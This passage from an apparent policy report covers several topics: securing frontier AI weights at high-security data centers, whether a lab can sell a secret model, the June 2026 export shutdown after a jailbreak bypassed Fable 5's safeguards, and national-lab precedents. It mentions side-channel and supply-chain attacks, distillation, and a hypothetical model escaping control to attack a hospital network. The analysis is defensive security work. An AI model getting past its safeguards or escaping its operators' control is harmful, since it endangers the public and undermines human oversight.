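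Inspection helps, but Harris and Harris say it can miss some tampering. A former intelligence official, applying the standard for weapons of mass destruction, told them that the only guaranteed defense is to control every component from the mine to installation. No country could do that for a gigawatt site before 2028.

A tampered controller would have difficulty sending model weights out of an isolated site with a cap on outgoing data, but it could still destroy its server on a chosen date without receiving any signal. Foreign parts therefore pose a greater risk of sabotage than of theft, and a lab can prepare for sabotage by keeping spare equipment and using several suppliers.

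The parts also differ in how much access they have. A power transformer is outside the Red Zone and never handles the weights, although changes in power use can reveal something about the computers it feeds. Harris and Harris saw a demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption alone. A management controller has far more access and is a small, simple chip, so an American replacement would be a good first purchase. Harris and Harris suggest that the government guarantee to buy enough of these replacements to make production worthwhile.

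### Training across several sites

Labs can link several smaller campuses instead of building one gigantic one. Microsoft, for example, designed its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work together over a dedicated fiber network. The SL5 Standard would forbid linking sites this way for protected models if the sites were separate weight enclaves, since weights may travel between enclaves only on encrypted drives.

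Suppose two sites train a 2-terabyte model together. In ordinary training, they would exchange updates about as large as the model after every step. A run of 100,000 steps at 30 seconds each takes 35 days of computing. If a courier needs six hours to carry the drives between sites after each step, deliveries would add 68 years of waiting. Extra drives would let the courier carry more data but would not shorten the trip.

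DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, needs far fewer exchanges because each site trains alone for around 500 steps before the sites combine their results. The same run would then need 200 deliveries and 50 days of waiting, taking 85 days in total instead of 35. The sites could keep working while the drives were in transit, but from increasingly outdated results. The original tests used models of at most 400 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, so the penalty at full scale is uncertain.

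*ICD 705 Facility Requirements* allows encrypted links between buildings on one campus through hardened conduits with alarms, so a lab could plausibly run a campus like Abilene as a single enclave. Fiber across hundreds of miles of open country is harder to guard, and former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that states have established ways of attacking even private lines. The rule on drives is therefore a small burden as long as one campus is big enough for the largest training run. If a run needs more than one campus, a lab under the standard would have to build a bigger campus or accept a smaller model.

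### Classified computing in 2026

The large cloud companies already run classified data centers. In November 2025 Amazon announced up to $50 billion for nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new government computing, with construction to start in 2026. That capacity is slightly more than Abilene's total power, but Amazon will divide it among its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, and GovCloud is for sensitive work that is mostly unclassified. Computers spread over several regions could not easily train one model.

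Amazon has also extended classified computing to defense contractors, who can run their own classified work on its Secret Cloud, as Konkel reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). A secret unit inside a frontier lab could in principle rent such a service, though officials would probably classify a leading model's weights one level above Secret.

In August 2026, Amazon and Nvidia announced that 100,000 of the 2 million AI chips in their wider agreement would go into data centers for federal agencies (Edwards 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). If all 100,000 were Blackwells in one place, they would have about a quarter of Abilene's computing power and a sixth of Colossus 2's. A site of that size would have been among the largest in the world in the spring of 2025. It could train a capable model, though not one at the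 frontier in 2026.

CoreWeave, which rents chips to the leading labs, plans to run its cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers for intelligence and defense agencies. Its partner Leidos, a defense contractor, will handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations (Constantin, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, 2026). This division of labor could suit a frontier lab, since the cloud company already knows how to run AI clusters and the contractor knows how to get a building accredited. But the plan is meant for government users and does not move CoreWeave's commercial customers into SCIFs.

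The largest possible addition, and the least certain, would come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told officials to produce a roadmap within 90 days that should include high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". Construction depends on money from Congress.

In November, the Army invited developers to lease sites at nine bases for commercial data centers with their own power plants (Wilkins, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, 2026). A base provides a guarded perimeter, but the data center would still need shielding and vetted staff.

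### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's August 2026 design for running finished models makes a secure site feasible by greatly limiting its functions. The facility has separate partitions, each with a narrow function, connected by one-way data diodes. For example, a question might enter through one diode and the answer leave through another.

The partitions exchange data under fixed rules, which engineers would verify formally by proving mathematically that the system can do only what its specification allows. Such proofs are impractical for the millions of lines of code in an ordinary AI cluster. RAND therefore keeps features to a minimum and works down from the overall concept to individual circuits, so that the critical parts are simple enough to prove. A proof still depends on the specification being right, and it cannot show that a factory built the circuit as designed.

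*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, by Comer of RAND and Young (2026), describes a design exercise that led to similar choices. They began with the losses a site had to avoid, then removed every process and feature it could do without. The result was a special-purpose site with fixed software, almost no staff, tight limits on what could be brought in, and a service that might be slow or intermittent. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

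This design would suit an intelligence analyst who can wait an hour for a model to read a thousand intercepted documents, but not a programmer whose agent calls outside tools hundreds of times a day. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use. Training is even less feasible because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data.

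Even so, a lab could train a model at an ordinary site and send a copy to one of these for the government's most sensitive work. That would protect the questions and answers and stop anyone from stealing the weights from the second site, but it would not protect the copy at the training site.

### Who would pay

Amazon expects to spend about $38 billion per gigawatt on its government program, and Stargate's $500 billion for just over nine gigawatts comes to about $55 billion per gigawatt. Nobody has published what Level 5 construction would add, but the nearest precedent, NSA's Utah data center, suggests that it could be expensive. The site cost $1.2 billion, according to NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011), or $40 million for each of its first 30 megawatts. Amazon expects to spend about the same per megawatt today, even though much of that money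 goes on chips. The Utah figure probably overstates the cost of security, however, because it also covers a great deal of office space and a site with room to double its power.

If security added 10% to the cost of a $40 billion site, that would be $4 billion, which the industry could afford. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* cites projections that the largest cloud companies' annual capital spending will pass $1 trillion by 2027. But the company paying for the building often doesn't own the model inside it. Oracle has little reason to shield OpenAI's racks unless OpenAI pays for it in the lease, and data center operators told Harris and Harris that their security rules come mostly from such contracts. OpenAI bears only part of the harm from a theft, which is why IAPS, like Nevo, expects private companies to spend too little on security.

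A sensible way to split the cost is by who benefits. Labs can pay for guards, barriers and isolated management networks, which cost little and also protect them from criminals. Public money makes more sense for things that every lab could use but none would finance alone, such as trustworthy management controllers, security features in AI chips and the first shielded site. The government could also promise to rent part of a secure campus for its own work, which would give a cloud company a reason to build it before any lab asked. Without that promise or an appropriation from Congress, a lab that wanted a Level 5 campus in 2028 would have to sign the lease now and pay the extra cost itself, while its rivals spent the same money on chips.

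## Selling a model that must stay secret

Selling access to the model is the obvious way for a lab to pay for a Level 5 campus, but it undermines the secrecy the campus is meant to protect. To serve customers, the lab has to copy the weights onto machines in many data centers, and rivals can use the model's answers for distillation. Anyone with an account can also learn what the model can do, and so which lines of research are worth copying.

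Many of those machines belong to other companies. When Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model in July 2026, the company had to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as in its own products (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Under the SL5 Standard, all of these machines would have to be inside weight enclaves.

### What a capped link could carry

An enclave could still answer customers' questions, but only over a link slow enough that stealing the weights through it would take months. With a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, 8.64 gigabytes can leave in a day. Models read and write text in chunks called tokens. A token is about three quarters of a word and takes up about four bytes, so the link's daily capacity is

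100,000 × 86,400 / 4 ≈ 2.2 billion tokens

Published traffic figures are far higher. Google's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is about 46 trillion a day, presumably counting both what customers send and what they receive. In February 2024, Sam Altman said OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day, a figure that covers output alone (quoted in Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think*).

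| | Tokens a day | Data a day | Multiple of the link's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link capped at 100 kilobytes a second | 2.2 billion | 8.6 gigabytes | 1 |
| OpenAI's output, February 2024 | 133 billion | 530 gigabytes | 62 |
| Google's API, October 2026, if a tenth is output | 4.6 trillion | 18 terabytes | About 2,100 |
| Google's API, October 2026, if all of it is output | 46 trillion | 184 terabytes | About 21,000 |

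The one-tenth share is a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if the true share were much lower. If only one token in a hundred were output, Google would still need more than 200 times the link's capacity. Compression might shrink the text to a quarter of its size, and a lab with 20 enclaves would have 20 links. Together these would cut the load on each link by a factor of 80, less than the 200 needed, and each extra enclave would be another place where someone could steal the weights. Raising the cap would defeat its purpose, because a link fast enough for 18 terabytes of answers a day could carry out a 2-terabyte model in under three hours.

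The capped link could serve a research staff if most of the text stays inside the enclave. OpenAI's heaviest internal user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, Altman said in Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). That is 3.3 billion a day, more than the whole link could carry. However, many of the tokens an agent uses are text it reads, often the same code repeatedly, and none of this text has to leave the enclave. Shared among 1,000 researchers, the link would give each about 1.6 million words a day, more than anyone could read.

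### Distillation by paying customers

A link too slow for the mass market is still fast enough for a rival to open accounts, send in a large set of questions and train its own model on the answers. In April 2026 the White House described Chinese labs doing this to American models with millions of queries, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would come to 8 gigabytes, which the capped link could carry in less than a day. At Google's scale, those answers would be hard to pick out among trillions of other tokens.

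*Threat Model*, a chapter of the SL5 Standard, lists a protected model's outputs as assets to guard, along with its weights and the lab's research. This makes sense for a lab that uses the model only internally, but a lab with customers has to release the outputs to them because the outputs are what it sells.

Distillation gives a rival less than theft would. The copy tends to be weaker outside the subjects the rival asked about, and the rival needs a good model to start from and chips to train it. A lab can also hide the model's reasoning, limit how much each account can use and check who its customers are. But it may discover too late that a customer is breaking its rules. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies, Nolan reported. The figure covers all violations, not just distillation, but it shows how much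 a lab can sell to customers it would have turned away had it known.

### Whether anyone else could pay

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and its operating loss was $693 million, so customers covered about 96% of its operating costs. (Its net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that had risen in value.) Mowshowitz puts revenue for the third quarter alone at $16.8 billion. Sales are also supposed to pay for the company's computing commitments.

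At the third-quarter rate, a government would need about $67 billion a year to replace the revenue from Anthropic's customers. The actual cost might be lower because the lab would no longer have to pay for the computing that serves those customers, unless it had already contracted to buy it. No current government spending on frontier models comes close to that amount. Each of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies was worth at most slightly more than one day of Anthropic's recent sales. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, which is about what Anthropic took in over nine months.

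The United States could afford this. It spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense, and $67 billion is about 7% of that. But that would cover only one lab, and Congress would have to keep appropriating the money for as long as the model stayed secret.

Investors have also supplied very large sums. Anthropic announced a single funding round of $65 billion, and Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026) estimated that its parent company would raise about $85 billion by selling shares. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, nearly two years of sales at the third-quarter rate. But investors invested because they expected many more customers. A lab whose best model was off the market could offer them only a government contract, or a share in whatever the secret research eventually produced.

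Google DeepMind is in a better position than Anthropic because its parent company, Alphabet, also earns money from advertising. Even so, Alphabet chose to raise outside money for its AI plans. Investors could probably fund a lab through a year or two of secrecy, but after that the lab would need money from customers or the government.

### The June 2026 shutdown

In June 2026 the US government unintentionally showed what happens when a lab may not sell its best model freely. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

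Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Just Security, the order required a license to release either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone, including Americans. It kept selling its older models.

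The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason. In a letter obtained by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, 2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics, and said it understood the problem to be a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor, already known software flaws. Administration officials said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

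Anthropic's later tests support its view of the jailbreak. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. The tests do not settle the larger question of whether Mythos-level hacking ability was safe to sell behind such safeguards.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, who had been without it for two weeks. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

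By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company also promised the government expanded early access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

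OpenAI faced a milder restriction with GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it launched the model on June 26 only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the limited launch.

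Neither company's model was classified, and the government was more worried about misuse than theft of the weights. But the shutdown showed how hard it is to sell a sensitive model only to approved people. A lab could check passports before opening accounts, as banks do, though this would take time to set up and would put off some customers. Selling only to a short list of vetted organizations is much easier but brings in much less money.

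### Whether this is licensing

The order's probable legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under this law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters about chips bound for particular buyers in China, but never one that covered every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that the controls covered providing access to a model as well as the model itself, which created uncertainty for cloud companies.

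Critics with very different politics called the result a licensing system. In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argued that the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) described "a licensing system in disguise" and objected that the controls did not appear to be based on an expert-led evaluation. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made a similar point about the AI executive order President Trump signed on June 2, which set up officially voluntary model testing. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) argued that OpenAI's wait for approval showed the government was not singling out Anthropic.

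The June 2 order, however, states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, read this as rejecting an "FDA for AI", but noted that the order builds much of what a mandatory system would need. Another article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

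These positions are more compatible than they sound. The disclaimer limits only the order that contains it, and Lutnick seems to have used a separate law that lets his department require licenses. Anthropic needed a license, for 18 days in Fable's case. OpenAI's delay looks more like the result of informal pressure, since the company agreed to a request two weeks after seeing what had happened to a competitor. A proper licensing system would have published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with similar protections. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the government's unpublished review framework covers.

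For a lab's revenue, the legal label on the restrictions matters less than the lack of warning. A business that depends on a model that may be withdrawn without notice has good reason to keep a second supplier. RANE warned that the restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad, which would cost American labs some of the income that secrecy is supposed to protect.

### Onto classified networks, and back off them

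The government already uses commercial models for classified work, under agreements like the one Google signed in April. The company supplies a copy of a finished model for a classified network and keeps selling the same model to other customers. NSPM-11, the June national security memorandum, directed agencies to adopt frontier models "without delay" and gave them 120 days to update their procurement rules. The Next Web reported that it also barred vendors from disabling or changing a system that troops depend on unless the government approves.

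This arrangement protects officials' questions and the answers they get, but it does not keep the model secret, because the same weights still run in commercial data centers.

Selling a classified model is much harder. Before anything moves from a classified network to an open one, someone has to decide that it contains no secrets. If officials classified a model because it embodied secret data or training methods, any of its answers might reveal some of those secrets. People could not check every answer. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so checking a trillion tokens a day would take more than six million reviewers. Software could do the checking, but the June shutdown began when researchers got around software that was supposed to block dangerous answers.

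The government could instead declassify the whole model once it became less sensitive. The lab could then sell it normally, and secrecy would have delayed the income without eliminating it.

### Older models, distilled models and internal use

A private lab could do much the same by selling older models and keeping the newest for itself. Anthropic came close to this in 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April and waited until June to sell a model of that class to the public. Nolan reported that its adjusted operating margin was 19% in the second quarter, higher than in any earlier quarter. A two-month delay therefore seems affordable, at least for a lab whose older models still compare well with its rivals'.

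Longer delays would be riskier. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz attributes this partly to customers finding its models weaker relative to the competition. If the US government imposed the same delay on every American lab, how long customers tolerated it would depend on foreign labs' progress. DeepSeek took about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. A delay much longer than that could leave American labs charging for models no better than ones anybody can download.

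A lab could also distill its secret model into a smaller public one. The secret weights would never leave the enclave, and reviewers would have one fixed set of answers to check instead of a continuous stream. A set of 100 billion tokens would take up 400 gigabytes, which the lab could send over the capped link in 46 days or carry out in one trip on an encrypted drive. Rivals could distill the public model too, but they would be copying a weaker model than the original.

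Fable 5 would not have protected Mythos 5 in this way. The two share an underlying model, so anyone who stole Fable's weights and removed the safeguards would have had a model with much the same hacking ability as Mythos.

The last option is to use the best model only for internal research. *Threat Model* makes this sound attractive because it predicts that, as a lab approaches fully automated AI research, more of its models' economic value will come from internal research and scientific advances than from serving customers.

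Spending on internal use doesn't yet show this. If 2,000 researchers each used $2,400 of AI a day, the median at OpenAI in October, the total over 250 working days would be $1.2 billion a year at list prices. That is less than 2% of Anthropic's annual sales at the third-quarter rate. The median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users use, and the price of computing is a poor measure of what a discovery is worth. The claim is still plausible as a forecast.

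But a research advance brings in no money until the lab sells something made with it, and the lab has to pay for computing every month. Although the prediction is a good reason to guard the newest model closely, it gives little reason to expect that a lab can do without customers.

A lab could combine these options by using each new model only for internal research for a few months, then selling it, or a distilled version, once a successor was ready. Only the newest model would need Level 5 protection, and a thief who broke into a commercial data center would get a model that the lab had already surpassed. How long the lab could wait before selling would depend on its lead over rivals. If the internal research sped up the successor, the lab could sell the older model while it was still better than anything its rivals had.

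## National laboratories run by contractors as a model

If a frontier lab had to keep its best model off the market, the government would probably have to pay for much of the work. The United States already funds secret research at its three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California. The government owns all three, but private organizations run them.

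### Who owns, employs and decides

The Department of Energy owns the land, buildings and equipment. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, hires a contractor to manage each laboratory. The scientists work for the contractor and are not civil servants. According to the department's guide to these contracts, the legislators who set up the system after the Second World War wanted to reconcile a government monopoly on bomb material with free enterprise.

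The contractor is usually a company created to run that one laboratory. At Los Alamos it is Triad National Security, whose main partners are Battelle Memorial Institute, the University of California and Texas A&M University, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Management Program Moves Ahead Without Protests*. Its contract can last ten years. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. AT&T ran Sandia for more than four decades, until 1993, without taking a fee, so a large technology company has done this kind of work before.

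The Department of Energy's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* states that the government sets the research goals and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations. For example, the director of Los Alamos, who works for the contractor Triad, can choose which physicist leads a project but cannot waive the physicist's clearance requirement.

The government reimburses the contractor's costs and pays a fee on top. Before each year begins, the laboratory's director and a federal official agree on a plan, such as the one NNSA (2024) published for Los Alamos. After the year ends, NNSA grades the contractor against the plan, as in its *LANL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026), and the grade determines how much of the fee the contractor gets. *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, by the watchdog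 group Tri-Valley CAREs, reports that Livermore's contractor earned about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million in fiscal 2025. For comparison, Anthropic's customers pay the company about that much every six hours.

The fee gives the government real but slow leverage. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste that Los Alamos had packed burst in an underground repository. NNSA paid the laboratory's contractor only about $6 million of a possible $63 million that year. The contractor kept running the laboratory until Triad took over in 2018.

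The government carries most of the risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, it covers a contractor's liability to the public for a nuclear accident, up to a limit in the billions of dollars. Contractors can still face fines for poor security. In 2007 the Department of Energy proposed fining the University of California $3 million after police found classified Los Alamos documents in a trailer during a drug investigation.

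No equivalent law covers damage by an AI model. A 1958 law lets agencies protect contractors against "unusually hazardous" risks, but officials would have to decide whether those risks include, say, a model escaping its operators' control and attacking a hospital's network.

### Open and secret work on one site

The weapons laboratories also do a great deal of unclassified science. arXiv, where physicists and AI researchers now post their papers, began at Los Alamos in 1991. A materials scientist there may spend her career on open research, publishing in journals and working with visiting professors, while a colleague who studies how plutonium ages needs a Q clearance and works in a separate fenced area on a separate network.

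Before staff publish anything, reviewers check it for secrets and give it a release number. Even the press release in which Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced its work with OpenAI has one. Reviewers rely on guides, refined over decades, that list which nuclear facts are secret on each topic. This lets staff publish a paper on how metals crack, for example, without revealing how a warhead works.

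AI research would be harder to divide. A more efficient training method improves both chatbots and cyberweapons, so reviewers could not clear the method for one and keep it secret for the other. They could more easily separate research by use, classifying work on weapons design and leaving work on translation open. That would protect some dangerous capabilities but few of the algorithmic insights a rival wants.

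Foreign scientists can work in some areas after screening, with a host who is responsible for them, but this also carries risks. In 2022 the intelligence company Strider counted 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and then gone on to research in China, only 15 of whom had been permanent staff. Congress later tightened the rules. Since April 2025, citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have generally needed a waiver to enter non-public areas of the weapons laboratories. An AI laboratory under the same rule would have trouble employing Chinese nationals even for unclassified work.

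### People and chips

The weapons laboratories are large employers with small computing budgets by the standards of a frontier lab. The laboratory figures below are rounded and describe the mid-2020s:

| | Staff | Annual spending |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | More than 16,000 | About $5 billion |
| Sandia | More than 16,000 | About $5 billion |
| Livermore | Nearly 10,000 | About $3 billion |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 5,300 | About $37 billion expected for computing from SpaceX alone |

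The laboratories spend about $300,000 per employee on everything, including buildings and experiments. Anthropic's expected payments to SpaceX come to about $7 million per employee.

The government spent almost $193 billion on contracts to run all of the department's contractor-run sites from fiscal 2006 through 2016, according to GAO. Anthropic's computing commitments, at $637 billion, are more than three times that sum.

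Security costs much less. NNSA spends about $1 billion a year on guards, fences and other physical protection across all its sites, several of which hold plutonium or bomb-grade uranium. That is less than the SpaceX payments total in ten days. Congress could easily afford to copy the laboratories' security for AI, but funding AI work at the laboratories' level would leave the scientists with far too few chips.

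### The Wen Ho Lee case

In the 1990s American intelligence learned that China knew details of the W88, one of the most advanced US warheads. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who had worked at Los Alamos for about 20 years. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, two days after a newspaper report on the suspected leak.

Investigators searched his computers and found that Lee had moved weapons-design files from the classified network to an open one and copied many of them to portable tapes. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offenses, but never with spying. He spent nine months in solitary confinement, then pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secrets. The judge apologized for how the government had treated him. A later Justice Department review found that investigators had settled on Lee and Los Alamos too early, when the W88 information could have come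 from many other places.

The case showed that a cleared insider could carry secrets across the gap between networks, and that investigators hunting for a spy had focused on the wrong evidence. The files came to about 800 megabytes. Sending them would take just over two hours at 100 kilobytes a second, the illustrative cap on data leaving a weight enclave. Nuclear design codes are closer in size to an AI lab's training software than to its model weights, so the national laboratories' experience is more useful for protecting algorithmic insights than for protecting models.

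Congress responded by creating NNSA in 2000 as a partly independent agency within the Energy Department. Congress also restricted visits by scientists from sensitive countries and expanded polygraph testing.

The National Academy of Sciences later showed why mass polygraph testing works badly. If 10,000 employees include ten spies and examiners set the test to catch eight of them, about 1,600 honest employees would also fail at the accuracy the academy assumed. Setting the test to fail fewer honest employees would let most of the spies pass. An AI lab looking for a few spies among thousands of researchers would face the same problem. The department eventually cut its own polygraph program back sharply.

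Security problems continued. In 2000 two hard drives containing weapons information went missing at Los Alamos and were found behind a photocopier. In 2004 the director halted nearly all work after an inventory listed two classified disks as missing, around the time a laser injured a student's eye. The disks had never existed, but someone had made bar codes for them that were never used. Some operations stayed closed for months, and estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million.

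### What security did to the laboratories

Former senator Howard Baker and former congressman Lee Hamilton investigated the missing hard drives in 2000 and found that the Lee affair, a wildfire and the search for the drives had badly damaged morale and productivity at Los Alamos. Staff had watched FBI agents question their colleagues and feared that an honest mistake could become a crime. Recruitment also suffered as Asian American academic groups urged scientists to boycott the laboratories. In 2002 a commission under John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary, warned that the department's policies risked harming both its science and its security.

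None of these reviews measured how much research the laboratories lost, and Baker and Hamilton could not separate the effects of the investigations from those of a fire that had forced the whole town to evacuate. Staff complained mostly about suspicion and the threat of prosecution, and less about locked rooms or separate networks, which they had accepted for years. An AI lab could use locked rooms and still avoid some of this damage by letting staff report mistakes without risking their careers.

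Complaints about the department's oversight began before the Lee case and continued after the reforms. In 2015, a commission counted more than 50 reviews of the laboratories over four decades. These reviews include the Blue Ribbon Commission's *Competing the Management and Operations Contracts for DOE’s National Laboratories* (2003) and the National Academy of Public Administration's *Positioning DOE’s Labs for the Future* (2013). Another panel concluded in 2014 that creating NNSA had failed as a reform.

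Legis1, summarizing a Congressional Research Service report, describes federal oversight of the laboratories as both too little and too much. Both can be true, because officials can check every travel form and still miss a serious failure. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at Y-12, a contractor-run site in Tennessee, and reached the outside of a building that stored bomb-grade uranium. Federal officials had known that security cameras were broken but had left the repairs to the contractor.

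That record is evidence against an assumption behind proposals for a government AI project, that a site would be secure because the state ran it. It also suggests a better division of work, favored by the 2015 commission, in which the government decides what the laboratory must achieve, the contractor decides how, and officials focus on testing the results. At an AI laboratory, officials could have government hackers attack the site instead of approving each new software package.

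### AI companies at the laboratories

The laboratories already work with AI companies, mostly as customers. In August 2025 Los Alamos announced that it was running OpenAI's o3 reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories share it for work that includes the aging of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats. Los Alamos had used Venado for open science for its first year, then moved it to the secure network as planned.

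OpenAI trained o3 elsewhere, on machines that Venado could not have replaced. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, while Meta's Llama 3 cluster had 16,384 chips of the same generation. Venado would therefore need nearly a year to do what that cluster did in 54 days. NNSA (2026) plans two larger machines with newer Nvidia chips at Los Alamos, Mission for classified work and Vision for open science.

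Anthropic's collaboration with NNSA shows how a company and an agency that does classified work can build something together without sharing all their secrets. NNSA staff spent a year testing in a secure environment whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level that the company's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones.

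NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of these from NNSA's examples, and NNSA checked the results. According to Anthropic, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were worrying, a far higher share than in real traffic. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would have a fair chance of flagging none of them. In real use, the classifier did flag harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, identified them as harmless.

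The method suits a problem that one side can reduce to a list. It would not work for joint research on a new model, where neither side knows in advance what the other needs.

Anthropic also supplied Claude to Livermore's staff and signed a wider partnership that it said could affect all 17 of the Energy Department's laboratories. In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (Axios, 2026) listed Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley among the places affected. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that in March the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. Livermore's researchers risked losing their main AI tool because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in which the laboratory had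 no part.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest link between the laboratories and the AI industry is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

By July 2026 the Genesis Mission had reached $5 billion, with several agencies contributing (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). Companies and other partners had promised more than $800 million in support (Department of Energy, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of the mission's projects, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). In October, *Energy Department Announces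 New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) reported a first-year total of 297 projects. The administration uses "super intelligence" in that title to mean AI in general.

Genesis applies AI to science, much of it open, and invites universities to take part. It is not a secret effort to build a frontier model, though people sometimes compare it to the Manhattan Project. It received more than 5,000 proposals, and Japan joined through a $1 billion information-sharing partnership, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Its total funding of $5 billion is less than Anthropic is expected to pay SpaceX in two months.

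The program's funding is also insecure. Darío Gil, the official in charge, told Axios that the program needed larger science budgets and a law of its own to survive changes of government. In November he denied reports that his office had diverted other research money to it. AIP, a publisher of science policy news, quoted a critic who complained that the administration had proposed a 7% cut to the department's Office of Science and canceled billions of dollars in grants. A laboratory training frontier models would need far more money every year, and a one-year gap in funding could leave it a model generation behind.

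### What an AI laboratory would need

The government replaces its supercomputers slowly, while Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year. The government ordered El Capitan in 2019 for about $600 million, less than Anthropic is expected to pay SpaceX in a week, and the machine was ready five years later. A Department of Energy timeline (2026) shows Frontier, another leading government supercomputer, running into a sixth year.

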